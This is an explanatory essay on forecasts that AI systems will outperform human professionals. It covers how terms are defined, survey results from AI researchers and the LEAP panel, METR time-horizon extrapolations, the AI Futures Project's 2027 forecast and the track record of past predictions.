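# Will machines outperform human professionals within a few decades without thinking like them?

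## What exactly is being forecast?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as diagnosing an illness or drafting a contract. Since the 1960s some researchers have predicted that these systems will one day do professional work better than professionals. One current version of the prediction is that machines will overtake doctors, lawyers, engineers, financiers and teachers within a few decades, without becoming like human minds.

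The forecast combines two claims, one about how well machines will perform and one about what kind of mind, if any, will produce that performance. Either could be true without the other.

In the late 1980s Richard Susskind, a British specialist in law and computing, worked with the lawyer Phillip Capper on the Latent Damage System, a program that told users when a claim for hidden damage had become too old to bring. Susskind and Susskind (2017) describe the program in *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?* Richard Susskind drew Capper's expertise as a decision tree with more than two million possible paths, which users followed by answering basic questions. Capper was the leading expert on the subject, and by his own account the program, which followed his reasoning, was better at it than he was.

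Early picture-recognition programs were the reverse case, because they neither worked like people nor performed as well. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs identify objects in photographs by looking for statistical patterns across millions of pictures that people have already labelled, rather than by imitating human sight. According to the economist Daniel Susskind (2026), in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*, the winning program first beat people in 2015, when it got 96 per cent of the images right.

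### What counts as outperforming

The statement that a machine outperforms lawyers leaves open which lawyers it outperforms, on how much of their work, at what price, and with how much human help.

Forecasters have used very different standards of human performance. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked AI specialists when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists other definitions. One compares machines with a typical human, one with a well-educated adult, and one with the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. A program slightly better than the median doctor would outperform half the profession but still be worse than many thousands of doctors.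 According to the legal review site Jotwell, Richard and Daniel Susskind make a related point, that a service that falls short of the very best professionals may still be no worse than the average one.

The forecast also depends on how much of the work machines must do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) treats each job as a bundle of tasks and asks when AI could do 50%, 90% and 99% of all the tasks that people are paid to do. It also distinguishes a collection of narrow programs that together cover the tasks from one broad system that can do nearly all of them. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives the example of radiology, where a tool for one task leaves most of the radiologist's job unchanged. The article also distinguishes tools that replace an expert from tools that work alongside one. A nurse with good diagnostic software might do better than a doctor without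 it, and whether that counts as a machine outperforming a doctor depends on how "outperforming" is defined.

The most careful definition in current use comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and people with strong forecasting records. In spring 2026 the survey's organisers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system at or above human level across most intellectual work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they defined it as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

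The 90th-percentile professional does better than about nine in ten colleagues. The definition uses performance in 2025 as the baseline, so the standard does not rise as professionals acquire better tools. The test covers every occupation, so a system that falls short in just one, such as actuarial work, fails it. Within each occupation, though, the machine may fall short on one task in ten, and those tasks could be the ones clients care about most. The cost limit is generous, since a machine could qualify at $1,000 for work that costs $200 in a lawyer's labour. The definition excludes physical work, including much of what surgeons do.

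The definition is still somewhat loose because it does not settle how much human supervision the machine may have, and it relies on more than half of the panellists agreeing that such a system exists. A footnote to the same publication describes the threshold as the year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version raises the comparison from the 90th percentile to the very top and omits the cost limit.

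Many forecasts are much less specific. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, closes its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the prediction has no definition attached, so it is unclear how anyone could score it a year later. Wording also has a large effect on the dates experts give, even for milestones that sound nearly the same. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues review, AI researchers put "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, 69 years earlier than "full automation of labour", meaning machines that could take over every occupation.

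### Capability and adoption

Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while adoption is people's actual use of it in paid or official work. A hospital may not use an excellent diagnostic program because the law requires a doctor's signature, because nobody has settled who pays for mistakes, or because the program does not work with the hospital's records. A firm may also adopt a mediocre program because it is cheap.

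Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages: the capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it; people then build it into widely used products and workflows; and later it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but having many users does not license software to practise medicine. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things.

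The claim that machines will outperform professionals is about capability. Survey designers often word their questions to preserve that meaning. Respondents to *Forecasting AI Progress*, for example, had to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury. The LEAP definition is slightly closer to adoption because it requires the system to be on sale at a tolerable price, but a system could meet it before any law firm had bought it.

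### How the machines are made and measured

Most of the systems now in question are large language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the network enormous amounts of text, broken into words and pieces of words. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the piece that actually came next. If the network gave that piece a probability of 50%, the penalty is −ln(0.5), about 0.69; if it gave only 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. The program adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. A network that has picked up some medicine or law can better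 predict the next word of a medical textbook or a court judgment, so training stores a good deal of both in the numbers.

A network fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that runs the code or checks the arithmetic. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can also let the finished model use more computation on each question, usually by having it write out its reasoning at length before it answers.

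An agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a set of files or a place to run code. The model writes out an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) names four drivers of recent progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation at the time of answering, and the software around agents.

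Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as ImageNet. They use them to compare systems with each other or with people. The evaluation group METR runs a benchmark that reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a task in software can take a skilled person and still be completed by the model at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 METR put a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes with 80% success, meaning it completed about four in five of the tasks that take an expert around three hours. Benchmarks become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory.

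### What "unlike human minds" can mean

In the plainest sense of "unlike", the machine reaches the answer by different steps from a human professional. Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, a short paper on their book of the same name, describe a Stanford University program that judges from a photograph whether a skin lesion is cancerous, about as accurately as leading dermatologists. The program searches for patterns shared with 129,450 past cases, which the Susskinds contrast with a doctor's judgment.

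A machine can also differ from people in what it does well and where it makes mistakes, whatever goes on inside it. A model may solve a problem that most specialists can't solve, then fail at something any trainee finds easy. Researchers often call this jaggedness. Sarma and colleagues describe an attempt to measure it with tests adapted from human psychology, in ten areas such as reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, reached 57% of the level of a well-educated adult overall and was severely weak in long-term memory.

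Machines also learn differently from people. No child learns to talk by predicting trillions of pieces of text, and no dermatologist sees 129,450 labelled lesions before starting work. But two learners can arrive at similar methods through different training, so a difference in training does not by itself prove that machines and people do the task differently.

The most contested sense of "without thinking like them" is that machines lack understanding or experience. In 2011 IBM's Watson system beat the two best human players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the philosopher John Searle responded that Watson did not know it had won. In their 2017 lecture, the Susskinds likewise describe machines as outperforming people "without being conscious or having cognitive states".

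A system can be unlike people in one of these ways and like them in another. The Latent Damage System followed a human expert's reasoning, but it never learned anything, because people wrote its rules, and few would say it had experiences. Each kind of difference also requires different evidence. Ordinary testing can reveal a strange pattern of errors, but a claim about process requires a look inside the machine, and there is no agreed test for experience. When the Susskinds wrote of "high-performing, unthinking machines" in a 2016 article, they did not separate process from experience. Their examples, such as programs that predict court decisions from past data, are good evidence of a different process but much weaker evidence that the machines lack understanding.

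### Where the forecast comes from

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) quotes this forecast and says he was wrong, though perhaps only about the timing. Simon was forecasting performance, and he did not predict that the machines would think differently from people. Open Philanthropy (2016), in a history of early AI predictions, quotes him as saying in 1957 that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". It also reports that many early researchers expected to find out within a few years how humans think and then to build machines that thought the same way.

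In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), Richard and Daniel Susskind argued both that machines would take over much professional work and that they could match experts without copying how they think. The book's main claim is that society will eventually "neither need nor want" professionals who work as their twentieth-century predecessors did (quoted from the book's opening pages in Bates, 2016, *book review the future of the professions including teaching*).

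The Susskinds expected machines to take on many professional tasks, sometimes alone and sometimes used by people with less training. This is milder than a prediction that machines will beat professionals at everything. The Susskinds describe six ways society might produce and share expertise in future, and only one of them has machines doing it without human involvement.

Their time scale is also vaguer than "a few decades". In the 2018 paper, they expect technology to help some professionals while displacing others "in the medium term", with displacement dominant only "in the long run". Their firmest date is in the 2016 article, where they expect most professionals to be replaced "within decades", partly by less-expert people and new types of expert. Among reviewers, practicePRO (2016), a Canadian legal publication, suggested two to three decades, or roughly 2035 to 2045, while 2Civility's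 *Future Law* put the end point several decades away. Jotwell called the authors "elusive" on the question.

The forecast was disputed from the start. *Automating the Professions*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, accused the Susskinds of quoting selectively from a study by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which rated many professional jobs, including surgeon and teacher, as unlikely to be computerised. AI researchers, company heads and forecasting panels now make their own versions of the forecast, and many of these concern only performance. For instance, a machine that thought like a lawyer would meet the LEAP definition just as well as one that didn't.

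## When do researchers and forecasters expect it?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the latest survey, the researchers gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2042. The LEAP panel's middle date for a system that beats strong professionals at desk work is 2050, assuming such a system arrives this century. The AI Futures Project, a small group that follows the newest models closely, thinks AI could well automate all white-collar work before 2028. Averaging these dates would make little sense because the three groups asked different questions and used different evidence.

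### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts tries to survey ordinary researchers as well as famous ones and people with strong views about the future. Grace explains in the project's *FAQ* that AI Impacts writes individually to every author it can find from six leading AI conferences and journals, up from two before 2023. It describes the topic only vaguely in the invitation and pays people about $50 to answer. The questions have stayed almost identical from round to round, so changes in the answers over time are more informative than any single date.

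In 2016, 352 researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. AI Impacts defines HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, 738 researchers put the 50% date at about 2060. That date fell to 2047 in October 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It fell again, to 2042, in a December 2024 survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The largest drop, of 13 years, came between the surveys before and after ChatGPT's launch.

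AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. In 2023 it also found that people with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond, and that those who did respond expected HLMI sooner. If people at the leading companies also expect it sooner, as seems likely, having too few people from both groups makes the published date too late. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their own field. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, and the respondents had seen none of the models of 2025 and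 2026.

When asked about full automation of labour, the same researchers gave a 50% date of 2098 in the latest survey, 56 years later than their date for HLMI. The date for full automation was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

These answers are hard to reconcile if taken literally, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts puts most of its questions to random subsets of respondents, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap of decades. The organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of separate, well-defined problems, while the name of a job makes them think of everything else the worker does, such as calming a frightened patient or working out what a client wants.

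Even the format of the question affects the forecasts, though it should make no difference. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the raw answers from 2023. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, such as 50%. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. In the first group, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. In the second, the median respondent gave only a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, twice as long as in the first group.

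Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one estimate and got a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The researchers disagreed widely, and the middle half of their probabilities for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

Both survey questions are broader than the forecast about professionals because they include physical work. A machine could outperform accountants long before it could lay bricks or fit a boiler. Respondents were not asked about professional work alone, but they would presumably have given earlier dates for it.

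### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked its panel a more relevant question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, using the definition based on the 90th-percentile professional, and then the year they expected this to happen, if it did. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, also said 80%, with a middle year of 2047.

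The year 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. To get the overall chance, one has to multiply by the 80%:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

On these figures the overall chance passes 50% somewhere around 2057.

The multiplication is only approximate, because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three panellists give 50%, 80% and 100% for AGI before 2100, and 90%, 30% and 50% for AGI by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 45%, 24% and 50%, with a median of 45%. Calculating the exact median would require each panellist's pair of answers.

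The answer also depends on what panellists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what machines will be able to do. Panellists might wait until a system has been at work for some years before accepting that it beats good professionals in every desk occupation. Or impressive demonstrations might persuade a majority too early. The delay seems more likely to shift the date measurably, since a single occupation where the system falls short is enough to justify a "no".

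### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

Instead of asking people for their opinions, some forecasters extend a measured trend. They most often use METR's time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve relating success to task length:

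p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The time horizon depends heavily on the level of reliability required. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at just over one. A β of 0.6 reproduces that gap, since 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 1.2 hours. At 99% success, which is nearer to what a patient expects of a routine prescription, the same curve would give about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it has too few tasks and the result would depend too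 much on the choice of curve.

When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (METR, 2026). The doubling time was 131 days measured from 2023 and 89 days measured from 2024. METR considers the trends at 50% and 80% very similar, so forecasters often apply the same doubling time to both.

In May 2026, the Mythos preview's time horizon at 80% success was measured at 3.1 hours. Reaching a working month, about 160 hours, would require a roughly 52-fold increase, or 5.7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that would take about 23 months, until spring 2028. If it doubles every seven months, it would take about 40 months, until autumn 2029. METR notes that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could as much as double a recent model's 80% horizon. But starting from 6.2 hours would save only one doubling,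 which is four or seven months, while the two doubling rates give dates about 17 months apart.

LEAP's panellists had seen this trend, but the experts evidently expected it to slow down. The median expert expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon doubled every four months from the Mythos figure, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026. Most panellists answered before METR published that figure, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, but even from there the trend would have reached eight hours in 2027.

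A forecast about month-long tasks also goes well beyond anything METR had tested. METR's set has about 230 tasks, none of them over 30 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks to try to fix this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

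This weakness matters for law and medicine. METR's original tasks are self-contained, come with full instructions, and have answers that a program can score. A lawyer's work often depends on years of dealings with the same client, and nobody may learn whether a contract was well drafted until there is a dispute. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it. Training has a similar limit because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics.

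METR also times people who are new to the project, such as a newly hired contractor. A professional who already knows the project would be faster, so an eight-hour task in the set may take that person much less than a day. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years if horizons double every four months and almost four years if they double every seven.

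Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, extrapolated from a much wider range of jobs. Experienced workers made over 60,000 judgements of how well models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. This is better evidence about ordinary office work than METR's, but the standard is much lower, because work counts as a success if it is only just good enough. A model could meet that standard on every task without outperforming any good professional.

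### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

The earliest detailed forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development. It comes from the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very rapidly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. It defines such a system as one that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

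The most important evidence for this change was a report METR had published five days earlier. METR staff had spent eleven weeks looking at internal data and interviewing researchers at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from using AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

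Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given under a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They then projected when the superhuman researcher would arrive in several ways. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median date of February 2027. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic staff's estimates of how much more productive AI makes them gave mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

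A result that was very unlikely under a model can mean that events are moving faster than expected, that the model is badly built, or that the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model and came to no firm conclusion. Outsiders can't check the measurement properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes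 a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much".

Some published figures also suggest a smaller effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If AI accounts for the same share of a 1.4-fold speed-up, its contribution is about 1.3 rather than 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth before the speed-up may have been unusually slow.

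Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared projections from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. On real work at Google, models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, and the benchmark projection was 41 times as long. At OpenAI, the figure was about 16 minutes after Naam adjusted for unclear instructions and broken tools, and the projection was 33 times as long. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only one of those inputs.

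Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.2 doublings. That is about three years if each doubling takes four months, and about five and a half if each takes seven. The low starting point alone would therefore delay the date only to between late 2029 and early 2032. More seriously, Naam finds that task length inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations require. But four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve.

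Naam's figures are compatible with METR's main finding, because an assistant that finishes only short tasks can still make a researcher much faster. They are harder to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's forecast, which requires AI to take over whole research projects within about a year.

### What people at the laboratories expect

Leading figures at the AI companies mostly give dates for automating AI research. Those dates are not forecasts about doctors or lawyers, since a system could automate AI research and still be poor at other professional work, such as teaching. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as predicting in May 2026 a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards its target of an AI researcher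 that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI behave as intended) by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's employees and a sample of the American public the same questions. More than half of the employees thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of at least 80% of the work they do now. Only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. Anthropic's employees see new models first, but they also work at a company whose business depends on rapid progress, and many of them do the kind of technical work at which AI is strongest. Even if they are right about their own jobs, they may not know much about nursing or litigation.

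### Why the dates run from 2027 to past 2050

Differences in definition explain a good part of the spread in forecasts. In one survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast date by 56 years. But definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and LEAP. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a system that beats the top experts decades sooner than the LEAP panel expects one that beats the 90th-percentile professional, even though beating the top experts is harder.

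They disagree mainly about whether AI will speed up AI research enough to change the pace of everything else. If a model makes researchers faster, the next model arrives sooner and makes them faster again. Extrapolating from past years leaves out this feedback, so it would give dates that are too late. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that the progress of 2018–2024 would soon be repeated in two years instead of six. Specialists in AI forecasting said 20% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose only to 18% when they assumed that AI had already beaten human researchers at month-long projects, so many of them evidently think that something other than a shortage of skilled researchers holds progress back.

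One candidate is research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (2026) found that the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, outperformed human experts at this, and that models' measured ability had doubled every three months since December 2025. Putting that trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model moves its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. But the test used tasks that give quick, easily checked results. In real AI research, finding out whether a change has improved a model can take a long time, and METR's staff found nothing useful among the tests that models designed for them.

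Shortages of chips and data could also slow progress. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander allows for later dates partly because he expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, and partly because fewer people work at the top of the human range, which leaves AI less to learn from. The lack of examples would matter most for forecasts in which machines must beat the best professionals, since a model can learn average legal drafting from millions of documents but has far fewer examples of the best. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress over the following twelve months. It had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles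 several times during the eleven weeks.

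## How accurate have such forecasts been?

Some of the best-known forecasts about AI gave dates that were decades too early. In the past two years, however, models have improved faster than most forecasters expected, at least on tests of mathematics and programming. Forecasts about jobs and economic growth have a different record. Most of the recent forecasts that can be scored looked only a year or two ahead.

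### Simon, Hinton and other early dates

In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1985 the most useful commercial programs each followed hand-written rules in one narrow field, as the Latent Damage System did a few years later. None of them could have done an ordinary office job. Simon's forecast also covered physical work, so it is still unfulfilled four decades after its deadline.

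In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has since won a Nobel Prize, advised people to stop training radiologists. He thought computers would read scans better than any human within five years and that the profession would then disappear. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion article, quotes a June 2026 interview in which Hinton explained why the prediction was wrong. He now calls it "way early".

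The part of the forecast about reading scans has held up better than the part about jobs. Hinton says that computers are now taking over interpreting scans and that about a hundred systems have US federal approval. But approval, which lets a company sell a program, doesn't show that the program reads scans better than a radiologist.

Radiologists' jobs did not disappear by Hinton's deadline of 2021. Townhall cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26% over the coming decades, though this is only another forecast and amounts to less than 1% a year if the growth takes thirty years. Hinton's first explanation is that cheaper scans led to more scans. If AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and hospitals then order twice as many, they need as many radiologists as before. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who didn't much like people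 and only interpreted scans.

Company heads have made similar mistakes over shorter periods. Of 11 well-known predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), five had come due by September 2026, and four of those had failed. One of the four was Hinton's, and the other three were for 2025. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce. The prediction that came true was of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a Google DeepMind model achieved in 2025. The website picks the "loudest" predictions, so its list probably makes forecasters look worse than they are. Todd judges the company heads less harshly, and finds that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

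### The milestones of 2016

AI Impacts' first survey is one of the few sources of dated predictions about specific kinds of work that are now old enough to check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the dates by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of matching or beating people at various tasks and jobs. The survey covered 32 milestones, each considered by at least 24 people. If such dates are well judged, about half of the milestones should be reached before their dates and half after.

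The researchers expected machines to outperform people at translation by 2024. By then, language models could translate ordinary text in widely spoken languages roughly as well as a fluent bilingual, so the forecast was about right by that standard. It was less accurate by the standard of professional translators, who still did better on much literary and specialist work, and on languages with little written text for a model to learn from.

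High-school essays came early. The survey's date was 2026, but ChatGPT could write a passable essay when it was launched in late 2022.

The forecast date for truck driving, 2027, has not yet passed. Driverless trucks carry freight on some American highways, but people still do nearly all the driving. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, because it was for when automating the job would become feasible. But these trucks can manage only certain routes and cannot yet do everything a driver does.

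The date forecast for surgery, 2053, is still too far off to check. The robots in today's operating theatres are mostly instruments that a surgeon controls, so machines are far from doing the whole job, which is what the researchers expected at this stage.

The respondents were most cautious about their own profession. Their median estimate for automating the job of an AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years, or roughly 2096 to 2140, depending on where they had taken their first degree. They expected surgeons' jobs to be automated more than thirty years earlier. The job of an AI researcher has not been automated yet, but METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes a date in the next century hard to defend.

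### Mathematics and other tests

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel. In August 2025 he had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard math problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel.

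He made the same mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. He expected models to score 23% by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year before that. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached it in April. Todd's own forecast of six hours seems to be on track.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, so it represents about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, but someone who sees only a two-point gain will expect the next gain to be small too.

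The forecasts were furthest off about unsolved problems. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take about thirty years, until about 2054, to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

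Other forecasters did better, though few expected a solution so soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, which covered any date up to 2040. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had assumed that models might get very good at hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, well before they could produce new ideas.

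Some people also think an influential forecast of AGI was too late, though the evidence for this is weaker. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it might take to train a system as capable as a human, and when developers could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that she was right about what would drive progress but that her date was about twenty years too late. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) suggests a likely cause. When forecasters put recent data into a similar model by Tom Davidson, its date moved from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and training methods had both improved faster than Davidson expected.

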